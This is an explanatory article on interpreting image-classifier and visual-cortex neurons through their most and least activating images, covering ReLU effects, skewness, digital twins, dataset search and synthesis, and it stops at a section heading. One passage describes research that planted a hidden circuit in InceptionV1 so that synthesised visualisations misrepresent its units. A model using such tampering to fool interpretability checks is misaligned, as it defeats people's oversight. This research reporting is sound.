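# Most and least activating images as explanations of a neuron

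## Neurons, activations and the images at each end of the range

A neural network that classifies photographs is made up of many thousands of small functions called neurons. Each neuron turns an image into a number called its activation. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that produce the highest activations. If all of them show dogs' heads, the neuron is probably some kind of dog-head detector. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have used much the same method to study living neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles input from the eyes.

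In a ranking of photographs by a neuron's activation, those at the top are the neuron's most activating images and those at the bottom are its least activating images. Most published explanations of neurons leave out the least activating images. Whether leaving them out loses anything depends partly on how a neuron computes its activation and partly on an old idea of what neurons are for.

### What a unit computes

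A neuron in an artificial network, or *unit*, takes in a list of numbers x₁ … xₙ. These are either pixel values or the activations of units in the layer before. The unit multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The result then goes through an activation function. In InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied in unusual detail, this function is the ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. So a unit has two values for each image: the pre-ReLU activation z, which can be negative, and the post-ReLU activation, which cannot. Only the post-ReLU activation goes on to the next layer.

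Activity in an earlier unit raises a later unit's activation if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the connections between units in InceptionV1, gives the example of curve detectors, which are units in an early layer that respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation in the layer before, and negative weights from those of opposing orientation.

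A unit with two inputs shows how the ReLU removes differences at the low end of the range. The inputs are the brightness of a left and a right pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with weights +1 and −1 and a bias of −0.2. White on the left and black on the right gives z = 0.8. An even grey, 0.5 on both sides, gives −0.2. The reversed edge, with black on the left and white on the right, gives −1.2. The ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the unit's output is the same for the grey and the reversed edge, even though z is much lower for the reversed edge.

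### From a feature map to one number

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of activations called a *feature map*, or channel. Researchers often explain the map as a whole because all its positions compute the same function, so "unit" can mean either a feature map or a single neuron.

Each position in the map depends on only part of the image, its *receptive field*. The term comes from physiology. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field "over which one can influence the firing of that cell". In a network, receptive fields grow with depth. A unit in the first layer covers a small patch of pixels, while one in a late layer may cover most of the image.

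To rank images, researchers have to reduce each image's grid of activations to one number. One way is to average over all positions. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic images that raise this spatial average. Another way is to take the activation at a single position. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) used the central activation when analysing a curve detector, and cropped each image to the receptive field of that position.

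The choice of how to reduce an activation map to one number can change which images rank highest. On a 14 by 14 map, an activation of 19.6 at one position and zero at the other 195 has the same average, 0.1, as an activation of 0.1 at every position. Averaging pre-ReLU values also causes a problem at the low end of the range, because a strongly positive patch can cancel a strongly negative one and place an image with strong activations of both signs in the middle of the ranking.

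### Explanation by example

A neuron can be explained by example by sorting the dataset from highest to lowest activation and showing the first *k* images. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes showing nine as common practice. Other methods also rely on the most activating images. For instance, Hamblin and colleagues point out that saliency maps, which are heatmaps marking the parts of an image that matter to a unit, amount to smaller, cropped versions of most activating images. Studies of how one unit feeds into another also commonly use top images to identify both units.

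Nguyen and colleagues list several weaknesses of explaining a unit by its most activating images. A photograph of a bird on a branch does not show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The dataset may lack the most informative images. A unit can also respond strongly to several kinds of thing while its top nine images happen to show only one. Nine images are a small sample. The ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, holds 50,000, so the top nine are fewer than one in five thousand. Borowski and colleagues mention a related criticism, that a feature that never brings a unit above 70 per cent of its maximum could be missed altogether.

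Researchers can also make an image instead of finding one. Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Each step is x ← x + ε·∂a/∂x, where x is the image, a is the activation and ε is a small number. Lowering the activation instead gives an image for the low end of the range. Without constraints, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise, so researchers add terms that favour smoother or more natural images.

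### The neuron as a feature detector

Neuroscientists were looking for the images that most activate a neuron before there were neural networks that classify photographs. Hubel and Wiesel began by shining round spots on the retinas of cats, but the cortical cells did not fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of that research, recounts how in 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into the instrument and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun".

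Hubel and Wiesel went on to find cells that were selective for lines. Their 1959 paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, was based on 45 cells, which they observed for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light and not at all to the same slit turned horizontal. By 1962 they had studied 303 cells, and for many of them, turning the stimulus by more than 5 to 10 degrees greatly weakened or abolished the response.

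Physiologists later found neurons that respond to increasingly complex stimuli, including faces and even a particular actress. Nguyen and colleagues describe how machine-learning researchers adopted the method of inspecting the stimuli that most activate a neuron. Olah and colleagues report detectors for curves, floppy ears, wheels and dogs' heads in InceptionV1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal case in which each neuron of an image classifier would fire only in the presence of one specific visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

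If a neuron only detects a particular feature, such as a dog's snout, we can learn little from its least activating images. They could be any images without a snout, such as beaches, keyboards or bowls of soup, and there is no reason to expect them to have anything in common. A peer reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, by Franke et al., a study of monkey and mouse visual cortex, summarized the classic view that excitatory neurons are active to some preferred stimuli "and otherwise silent".

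Low responses are also harder to measure than high ones. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, and the cells in the 1959 study fired only about 0.1 to 10 times a second at rest, so their rates had little room to drop. The ReLU similarly prevents an artificial unit's activation from falling below zero. If thousands of images all produce an activation of exactly zero, any list of the nine "lowest" is an arbitrary selection from them.

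A low resting firing rate can hide inhibition. Hubel and Wiesel divided most receptive fields in the cat's visual cortex into excitatory regions, where light raised the firing rate, and inhibitory regions, where light suppressed it or triggered a burst when turned off. In many cells the resting rate was too slow or irregular to show suppression directly, so they first raised it by lighting an excitatory region. The inhibition then always appeared. Lighting both regions at once usually produced little or no response. This early work therefore described what suppressed a cell as well as what excited it, although the preferred stimuli became more famous.

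The equivalent remedy is easier for an artificial unit, since anyone with the network can read z before the ReLU. Hamblin and colleagues question the use of knowing that an image produces a large negative value if the ReLU discards that information. This is a good objection to treating a very negative value as a signal to the next layer, which receives zero for both −0.2 and −1.2. It is a weaker objection to looking at the images, because the unit's weights that produced the −1.2 also act on images where excitation and inhibition are both present.

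### Showing the whole range

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, was an early exception to the focus on top images. It shows the whole range of activations for one InceptionV1 unit, number 492 in the layer mixed4a. The display starts with an image synthesised to make the unit's activation as low as possible, followed by dataset photographs with minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive and maximum activations, and ends with an image synthesised to raise the activation. The display must use pre-ReLU values, because some of the activations are negative.

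The same unit appears elsewhere in the article as a warning against relying on photographs alone. Its top photographs suggest that it responds to buildings, but the synthesised image suggests that it may respond to sky.

The three authors give the low end a modest purpose. Their display appears in a discussion of diversity, where they worry that even genuine examples can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit represents. They argue that dataset photographs have an advantage here because a researcher can look across the whole spectrum and see what activates the unit to different extents, whereas optimisation generally yields one extremely positive image and, with some creativity, a very negative one. They do not name the low images or call them the opposite of the high ones.

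The 2017 article then returns to the top of the range and to ways of making synthesised images differ from one another. One unit looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads until more varied images suggested that it responded to fur texture. Its dataset examples included a spoon of about the right colour and texture. The article gives worked examples like this of finding more facets at the high end, but for the low end it only displays images. Borowski and colleagues, who compared ways of presenting units and tested some of them on people, credit the article with the occasional practice of showing both ends together.

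### Units that respond to several things

Another problem for the feature-detector idea is that some units respond to several unrelated things. Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that no subtle quality unites these, because synthesised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They call such a unit *polysemantic*. The top nine images of a polysemantic unit may show a mixture of its features or only one of them, and the same could be true of its least activating images.

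One explanation is *superposition*, which Elhage and colleagues define as the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions (a layer of 500 units has 500 dimensions). *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the two concepts in its title. Superposition describes how a whole layer stores its features, while polysemanticity describes a single unit. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case of superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still detect which one is present.

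When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere, so when one is present, others seem slightly present as well. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then recover it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when most features were absent most of the time. At first they stored features in pairs, with the two features in each pair assigned exactly opposite directions.

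The smallest version has two features, A and B, a single dimension with W = (1, −1), and a bias of zero. A alone gives h = 1, and the ReLU recovers (1, 0). B alone gives h = −1 and recovers (0, 1). If both are present, h = 0 and both are lost, which adds little to the average error if it seldom happens. When inputs are ranked by h, every input at the bottom contains B, so the low end looks orderly, although A and B may be unrelated apart from sharing a dimension. These are toy networks on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Still, the example shows that the low end can be orderly even if A and B are not opposite in meaning.

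Three questions about a neuron's least activating images need separate answers. Do the images share a feature? If so, is it the opposite of the neuron's preferred feature along some recognisable dimension, as dark-to-light is the opposite of light-to-dark? And do people who see both the least and most activating images predict the neuron's response to a new image better than people who see only the most activating ones?

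## What counts as a least activating image, and how such images are found

Before checking whether a neuron's least activating images share a feature, a researcher must define "low activation". The term can mean at least four things: close to the neuron's typical value, exactly zero after a ReLU, strongly negative before the ReLU, or below the resting firing rate of a biological neuron. These definitions can select entirely different images.

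### Four meanings of low activation

Suppose a unit gives ten images these pre-ReLU activations:

−4.1, −2.3, −0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 1.1, 2.8, 6.0

The median is −0.15, so the most typical images are those at −0.2 and −0.1. Such images are *non-activating*, meaning that the unit responds to them about as it does to most images. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used such images in *A Tale of Two Tails*, a study of V4, an area in the middle of the macaque visual pathway. For each neuron they modelled, they took equal numbers of images from just below and just above the median. They call these images "non-preferred" and those at the very bottom of the ranking "anti-preferred".

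After the ReLU, six of the ten images have an activation of zero, including the image at −4.1 and the two near the median. Only the pre-ReLU values distinguish the images that strongly inhibit the unit, at −4.1 and −2.3, from those that hardly affect it.

Hamblin and colleagues found images that had little effect on the curve detector they analysed and images that suppressed it. To estimate how much each activation in an earlier layer raised or lowered the detector's activation, they multiplied it by the gradient of the detector's activation with respect to it. They then summed the positive and negative products separately. For crops of uniform colour, both sums were close to zero. The lowest-ranked crops had a large negative sum and showed curves at opposing orientations. Other images had large positive and negative sums that nearly cancelled, so a middling activation does not mean the image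 had no effect on the detector.

Researchers usually record only a living neuron's spikes, not the balance of excitation and inhibition behind them, but they can compare its firing with a *baseline*, such as its rate while the animal looks at a blank grey screen. Gondur and colleagues showed monkeys images for about 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey, while the monkeys held their gaze still. The anti-preferred images pushed the neurons' firing below the rate in the grey period that followed. The researchers had expected these images to be mostly featureless and faint, like the grey screen.

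That comparison has a weakness, because the grey period came straight after the image. Hubel and Wiesel saw bursts of firing when an inhibitory light went off, and a similar rebound here would raise the rate in the grey period and make the suppression look deeper than it was. However, Gondur and colleagues plot the firing of one example neuron over time, and its rate did fall below baseline in response to the image itself.

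A drop below baseline is also a signal that other neurons can receive, which a ReLU unit's negative values are not.

### Ties at zero

Ranking the ten images by pre-ReLU activation gives a unique bottom three, at −4.1, −2.3 and −0.9. After the ReLU, six images tie for last place at zero, so there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three of them. Only one of these sets matches the pre-ReLU bottom three. Another, made up of the images with pre-ReLU activations of −0.6, −0.2 and −0.1, has no images in common with it.

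Sorting software usually doesn't break ties at random, and many routines keep tied items in their original order. If a dataset's files are ordered by class, the "nine least activating images" of a unit that is silent on most images may be nine photographs of the same kind of fish. Their similarity would seem to reveal something about the unit, but it would only reflect the order of the files.

The ReLU also removes the difference between non-activating and least activating images whenever it sets a unit's activation to zero for more than half the dataset. In the example, the median and minimum activations after the ReLU are both zero.

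Averaging a post-ReLU feature map over all its positions makes exact ties rarer, because the average is zero only if every position is zero. But it doesn't recover the differences between negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. On a 14 by 14 map, an image with pre-ReLU values of −4.1 at 195 positions and 0.1 at the last one has a post-ReLU average slightly above zero. It would rank as more activating than an image with −0.1 everywhere, even though it inhibits the unit far more. Ranking on pre-ReLU values avoids both the ties and the misordering.

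### One tail or two

How much there is to find at the low end depends partly on the shape of a neuron's response distribution. In a *one-tailed* distribution, most images produce similar low responses and a few produce very high ones. A *two-tailed* distribution also has images that fall well below the typical response. Gondur and colleagues used skewness to tell the two apart. For N images with activations a₁ … a_N, mean ā and standard deviation σ, the usual formula is:

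κ = (1/N) Σ ((aᵢ − ā)/σ)³

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives most of the weight to extreme values. κ is zero if the two tails balance and positive if only the high tail is long. An exponential distribution, in which the lowest value is the most common and higher values are increasingly rare, has a skewness of 2. The neuron's values for the ten images above have a skewness of about 0.66 before the ReLU and 1.89 after it.

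Gondur and colleagues took values near 0 to suggest two tails and values near 2 to suggest one. They recorded 219 neurons in V4 and also used public recordings from V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognising objects. For comparison, they measured post-ReLU units in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and in four other networks.

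| Neurons or post-ReLU units | Median skewness |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, early layer | 0.99 |
| ResNet50, middle layer | 2.06 |
| ResNet50, late layer | 4.43 |
| AlexNet | 2.02 |
| VGG-19 | 1.34 |
| Xception | 0.94 |
| NASNetMobile | 0.44 |
| Macaque V1 | 1.17 |
| Macaque V4, new recordings | 0.87 |
| Macaque V4, public recordings | 0.41 |
| Macaque IT | 0.69 |

Skewness rises steeply with depth in ResNet50 but not in the macaque data. The early ResNet50 layer has skewness close to that of V1, but the late layer's is far from that of any recorded area. Gondur and colleagues conclude that most real neurons have anti-preferred images, and that post-ReLU units, especially deep ones, often have only preferred images.

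This contrast does not hold for every network. Xception's units have about the same skewness as the V4 neurons, and NASNetMobile's have less. Gondur and colleagues suspect that NASNetMobile's design, which repeatedly adds the outputs of several layers together, keeps its units' activations so high that the ReLU rarely sets them to zero. The ReLU also accounts for part of the contrast. In the ten-image example, applying it nearly tripled the skewness without changing the unit's weights.

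Skewness (κ) cannot show whether the low tail goes below baseline, because adding a constant to every response leaves κ unchanged. NASNetMobile's units, for example, have two tails but no negative outputs. A κ of zero also does not guarantee that there are extreme images, since a distribution spread evenly between two limits has a κ of zero too.

Random variation in firing also affects κ. If spikes arrive at random with an average count of λ (a Poisson process), the counts have a skewness of 1/√λ. A neuron that fired 15 spikes per second regardless of the image would average 1.5 spikes in 100 milliseconds and score about 0.82. In one check, Gondur and colleagues used a separate V4 dataset with better-isolated neurons but only one presentation of each image. The median κ was 1.38 overall and 0.85 among neurons that fired more than 15 spikes per second. They take the 0.85 as support for their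 own 0.87, but a neuron with no image preferences could score about the same. Random variation affects their main recordings less because they averaged the responses to repeated presentations, typically more than five per image.

The check on better-isolated neurons addressed another worry, that an electrode can pick up several neurons at once. Adding enough one-tailed responses together produces a more symmetrical distribution. Gondur and colleagues tested this by summing artificial units with a skewness of about 5. They needed around 400 units to bring the skewness down to 0.87, but an electrode is likely to mix only two or three neurons. Sums of three units still had an average skewness of 1.87, so mixing is an unlikely explanation for the two tails.

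### Screening a dataset

The simplest way to find least activating images is to run a large dataset through the network:

1. Choose the value to rank by, which for a ReLU unit should be the pre-ReLU activation.
2. Prepare every image in the same way, including its size, its crop and, if necessary, its contrast.
3. Record one number for each image and sort the images by it.
4. Take the lowest *k* images, and check for ties and for how far the images lie from the median.

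The last check matters because every dataset has nine lowest-activating images, even if the unit's activations have no low tail. If the lowest values are barely below the median, those images are non-activating.

Screening a living neuron takes an extra step, because an animal can't look at half a million photographs. Gondur and colleagues used a *digital twin*, a network that learns to predict a recorded neuron's responses and can then stand in for it. They showed their monkeys about 1,000 different images per recording session, and after about ten sessions per animal they had a small model of each neuron. They ran roughly 500,000 images through the models and kept the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest for each neuron (twelve of each for the second monkey). In the next session they showed the monkeys these images, mixed with about 750 random ones.

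The real neurons' responses largely matched the predictions. For the typical neuron, the median response to the predicted most activating images was higher than the responses to 98.5 per cent of the random images. The median response to the predicted least activating images, which were supposed to be among the lowest ten in 500,000, was higher than the responses to only 5.5 per cent of the random images. The models thus found the low end, though somewhat less exactly than the high end.

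Electrodes shift slightly between sessions, and the researchers could not be certain that they were recording the same neurons, so they paired each model with the neuron whose responses to the random images it predicted best. Since the pairing used only random images, it did not depend on how the neurons responded to the extreme ones.

### Keeping blank images from winning

A search for the lowest response can have a trivial result. Take a unit that adds up two squared filter outputs:

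a = (u·x)² + (v·x)²

Here x is the list of each pixel's difference from mid-grey, u and v are lists of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the products. The activation is never negative. A blank grey image (x = 0) always reaches the minimum, and very faint photographs come close to it. The bottom of the ranking would then be full of fog and empty walls, from which we would learn little about what the unit distinguishes.

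The usual remedy is to give every image the same overall contrast. The L2 norm measures this as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences:

‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

Multiplying x by c/‖x‖₂ gives every image a norm of c. The two-pixel unit from the previous section has weights +1 and −1 and a bias of −0.2. Its activation is −1.2 for a reversed edge, black on the left and white on the right, but only −0.3 for a faint version with brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55. Without a fixed norm, the faint edge would rank close to even grey, which gives −0.2. The strong and faint edges differ from mid-grey by (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.05, 0.05), so fixing the norm makes them the same image. The even grey drops out of the ranking because no multiplication can give it contrast.

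Images with the same norm can still differ in how much they can affect the unit. A photograph may have most of its contrast outside the receptive field, where the unit cannot respond to it, so researchers need to crop or mask the image before measuring the norm. Some patterns inside the receptive field also have no effect, such as any pattern with u·x = 0 and v·x = 0 for the unit with two squares, which gives zero even at full contrast. Fixing the norm removes blank images from the bottom of the ranking, but the images that replace them may have nothing in common except that they fail to excite the unit.

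In the V4 study, low contrast does not seem to explain why some images activate a neuron least. Gondur and colleagues compared the most and least activating images for each modelled neuron and found that, averaged across neurons, the two sets differed little in contrast. Some of the least activating images were as vivid as the most activating ones.

### Searching millions of images

Which image activates a neuron least depends on which images are in the dataset, so a dataset without faces cannot show that faces suppress the neuron. If the dataset in the ten-image example lacked the images at −4.1 and −2.3, the three lowest activations would be −0.9, −0.6 and −0.2, and the last is almost at the median.

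Gondur and colleagues tested how much the size of the collection matters for one modelled V4 neuron. They searched samples of increasing size, up to 30 million images, and found that each equal gain in response required multiplying the number of images. The extreme response r from a search of K images followed roughly:

r ≈ a + b·log₁₀K

where b is positive for the highest response and negative for the lowest. Going from 10,000 images to 100,000 therefore moves the extreme about as far as going from 100,000 to a million, although the second step takes 900,000 extra images. A distribution with an exponential tail would behave in this way. It has no natural stopping point, so a larger collection would be expected to contain an image that is slightly more extreme.

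The images changed along with the numbers, and the most and least activating images resembled those from the full 30 million only once the search covered a million. The ImageNet validation set has far fewer than a million images. This result concerns a single modelled neuron, and a unit that detects a simple edge may need far fewer images, but it is a reason to repeat a search on a second, larger dataset before describing what the least activating images show.

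Running 30 million images through a model for every neuron is slow, and it is impossible during a recording session. Gondur and colleagues built ImageBeagle, which shortens the search by using a map of which images resemble each other. For each of the 30 million images, they stored a list of 1,000 near neighbours, measuring similarity by the distance between activations in a middle layer of ResNet50. Computing exact lists would have taken more than a year, so they started with random neighbours and kept replacing them with closer ones for about 500 hours.

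A search for a least activating image then alternates between two stages:

1. In the global stage, ImageBeagle tests a batch of images from a set of 10,000 that the researchers selected to be as different from one another as possible.
2. In the local stage, it starts from the best image found so far whose neighbours it has not yet tested. It tests those neighbours, moves to the one with the lowest response and repeats this until no neighbour is lower. After several such walks it returns to the global stage.

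The search stops after a fixed number of tests. After testing about 10,000 images, ImageBeagle often found one nearly as good as the best of all 30 million, and it did much better than picking the same number at random. It also beat random picking for model neurons from V1 and IT.

The procedure can miss the least activating image because each walk goes only downhill and can get stuck at an image that is lower than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. The global stage keeps supplying new starting points for this reason. The map also depends on ResNet50's measure of similarity, and its creators warn that the approximate neighbour lists may fail for some kinds of image. Besides photographs, the collection includes about five million images from DiffusionDB, a set of pictures made by a text-to-image model, and about three million artificial stimuli such as bars, gratings and coloured letters.

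### Synthesising an image for the low end

Synthesis does not depend on a collection in the same way. To make an image for the low end, a researcher reverses activation maximisation and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers the unit's pre-ReLU activation z:

x ← x − ε·∂z/∂x

After each gradient step, the researcher can rescale the image to a fixed norm, and may repeat the process hundreds of times. For a living neuron, the gradient comes from the digital twin.

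The procedure has to use the pre-ReLU value, z. Once z is negative, the post-ReLU activation and its gradient are both zero, so the pixels would stop changing. An image that reached −0.1 would never get to −4.1.

For a unit that only computes a weighted sum of pixels, the most and least activating images can be calculated directly, without repeated steps. Among images x with norm c, z = w·x + b is highest for c·w/‖w‖₂ and lowest for −c·w/‖w‖₂. The two images are exact negatives, with light and dark reversed and each colour replaced by its complement. Deeper in a network, the gradient changes from image to image, so the two synthesised images need not be negatives of each other.

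To keep noise out of the image, researchers minimise z(x) + λR(x), where R is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its strength. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reviews the main penalties and constraints. Early methods penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, blurred the image during optimisation, or required the activation to persist under small shifts and other transformations. Later methods described the image as a sum of waves instead of pixels, which makes it easier to suppress fine-grained noise. A method called MACO also fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up. Other researchers have used generative models that produce only realistic pictures, but then it is hard to tell which parts of the result come from the unit and which from the generative model.

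Many methods penalise a large L2 norm to stop pixel values from becoming too extreme. When the goal is a low response, this penalty favours a blank image, which already produces a low response in some units. Fixing the norm avoids this problem.

VITAL makes a new image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images that strongly activate the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the real images and of the new one, and penalises the squared difference between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel typically has the values 0, 0, 1 and 9 in real images, and the new image has 0, 9, 9 and 9 because the same pattern appears three times. The sorted lists differ by 0, 9, 8 and 0, for an average squared difference of 36.25, so the optimisation removes the repeats. VITAL can also weight each activation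 by its estimated relevance to the unit, for example to keep background grass out of the image for a unit that responds to an animal's ear.

Görgün and colleagues designed the method to produce most activating images. A version for least activating images could start from the least activating photographs, but it would have the same problems as screening. If it started from twenty tied photographs that were chosen only because they came first in the dataset, the resulting image would look realistic but show nothing specific to the neuron.

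### Whether synthesised images can be trusted

Synthesised images usually produce more extreme predicted responses than natural images do. For the V4 model neuron in the search test, they produced responses of 6.5 and −3.5 in arbitrary units, beyond the response to any of the 30 million images. They also varied much less than the most and least activating natural images.

Gondur and colleagues could check this in real neurons because they had shown their monkeys both kinds of image. For 130 neurons in two animals, they compared responses to natural images that the models selected from a pool of 500,000 with responses to images that the models synthesised. Responses to the most activating images did not differ significantly between the two kinds (p = 0.51). Among the least activating images, the natural ones suppressed the neurons significantly more (p < 0.02), even though synthesis is meant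 to find the most extreme image possible.

Gondur and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the models and the neurons. A plausible reason is that gradient descent exploits anything that lowers the model's prediction, including its errors. The models learned from natural images, so their errors are likely to be larger for images unlike any photograph. That does not explain why only the least activating images were affected, and Gondur and colleagues call for more systematic comparisons. Until then, a synthesised least activating image for a biological neuron needs to be confirmed by a recording.

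This mismatch does not arise for artificial units, because the researcher optimises the unit itself, but the images can still mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by tampering with a network. They added to InceptionV1 a small circuit containing a classifier that could tell photographs from synthesised images with over 99 per cent accuracy. The circuit passed on the activation of one unit, such as a feather detector, for photographs and that of a different unit for synthesised images. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, but its synthesised images were now unrelated to how its units responded to photographs.

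Few networks will contain a circuit like that, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class unit in the last layer and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthesised cat's activations were about as different from those of cat photographs as a pizza photograph's were. The score rose only in the last third.

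The test used one network, one synthesis method from 2017 and only most activating images. It would be hard to repeat for least activating images. A cat unit's most activating image can be compared with photographs of cats, but no class of photographs corresponds to its least activating image. VITAL addresses the weakness fairly directly by matching the activations of real images in earlier layers. A good score on this test would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for other methods, because VITAL optimises its images for something close to what the test measures.

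### Sampling the whole range

Even with better synthesis, the extremes would not be enough to predict a unit's other responses, because Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a function's lowest and highest points, and its values there, does not in general allow anyone to predict the rest. For example, a unit that responds to a single number between 0 and 1 might have its minimum at 0 and its maximum at 1. It could stay close to its minimum until just before 1, or jump close to its maximum just after 0, and the two extremes would be the same in both cases. Without further knowledge of the unit, no method can guarantee a better prediction than guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum for every input, or even guarantee a correct answer about which extreme a new response will be closer to.

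The proof covers neural networks in general, but it concerns the worst case. Real units may be much more regular than the functions it allows for, and experiments are needed to find out whether people and models can predict them from their extremes. The proof is still a reason to look at images between the extremes as well, like those Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's article shows for unit 492.

Such images can be chosen at equal steps in rank or at equal steps in activation. Picking four of the ten example images by rank (first, fourth, seventh and tenth) gives activations of −4.1, −0.6, 0.3 and 6.0. Picking the images nearest to four equally spaced activation levels gives −4.1, −0.6, 2.8 and 6.0. The two selections differ much more in a real dataset, because most images have activations close to the median. Equal steps in rank then produce mostly non-activating images, while equal steps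 in activation show how the images change as the response moves towards either end.

Images chosen by activation alone may have little in common from one step to the next, so it can be hard to see what is changing. ImageBeagle can instead connect a neuron's least and most activating images by a path through its map of neighbours. Each image on the path resembles the one before it, so a viewer can follow the changes in appearance and response together. However, there are a vast number of other paths between the two images, and another path might pass through quite different pictures.

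## Do the least activating images of a neuron share a feature?

A neuron's least activating images are *coherent* if they resemble each other more than they resemble random images from the same collection. This comparison is necessary because researchers often crop, mask and rescale all their images in the same way, which makes any two look somewhat alike.

The main evidence on whether a neuron's least activating images share a feature comes from Franke et al., who studied neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice. Much less is known about units in artificial neural networks.

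### Recordings and digital twins

The macaque data cover 453 neurons in V1, from an earlier study, and 394 newly recorded neurons in V4. Each set came from two monkeys. Each trial began with 300 milliseconds of blank grey screen while the monkey looked at a small red dot. Fifteen images followed without gaps, each shown for 120 milliseconds. Most images appeared only once, but the researchers repeated a small test set (75 images for V1 and 150 for V4) 20 to 50 times to average out random variation in firing.

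Franke et al. then built a digital twin of each neuron. The first part of a twin is a network that turns an image into a grid of features, and all neurons in an area share it. The second part is specific to the neuron and learns where the neuron's receptive field is and how much weight to give each feature there. For V1, the shared part was an early stage of an image classifier called ConvNeXt, which they adjusted to fit the recordings. For V4, they used a deeper layer of a ResNet50 and left it unchanged.

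The last step of the V4 twin affects what happens at the low end. The twin adds up its weighted features to get a number z and converts it into a predicted response:

f(z) = z + 1 if z > 0, and eᶻ if z ≤ 0

Like a firing rate, f(z) is never negative, but unlike the ReLU, it never becomes completely flat. A z of −4 gives 0.018 and a z of −5 gives 0.007, so the twin ranks the second image below the first instead of tying them at zero, even if the real neuron would not fire for either.

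A twin was included only if its predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to the test images. That is a fairly low bar, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the V1 neurons (443) passed, but only about half of the V4 neurons (205) did.

Franke et al. tested coherence in the neurons with a skewness below 2, which they call *non-sparse*. These neurons tend to have higher firing rates during the grey screen, so an image can lower the rate by more. There were 315 in V1 and 168 in V4.

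### Turning resemblance into a number

The researchers ran two collections through the twins: about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 200,000 computer-rendered scenes. They masked the area outside the approximate receptive field and gave every image the same L2 norm. The photographs supplied most of the examples they show for individual neurons, but they measured coherence on the rendered scenes, in five steps:

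1. For each neuron, take the ten scenes with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest.
2. Run them through DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair within a set of ten. Ten images make 45 pairs.
4. Compute the similarity between each of the ten and each of ten random scenes, which makes 100 pairs.
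5. Measure how far apart the two groups of similarities are.

The similarity in steps 3 and 4 is the cosine of the angle between two lists p and q:

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖₂ ‖q‖₂)

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For step 5, the researchers used *d-prime* (d′), a measure from the study of how well people can tell a signal from noise. It is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. When the two groups have different spreads, a common version is:

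d′ = (μ_w − μ_r) / √((σ_w² + σ_r²) / 2)

Here μ_w and σ_w are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within the set of ten, and μ_r and σ_r are those of the similarities to random images.

Suppose a neuron's ten least activating images have an average similarity of 0.55 to each other (standard deviation 0.12) and 0.40 to random images (standard deviation 0.08). Then d′ is 0.15/0.102, or about 1.5. If both groups of similarities follow a bell curve, two images from the set would be more alike than an image from the set and a random image about 85 per cent of the time. If the average similarity within the set were only 0.44, d′ would be about 0.4. Franke et al. regard values below 0.5 as low.

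### Coherence in macaques and mice

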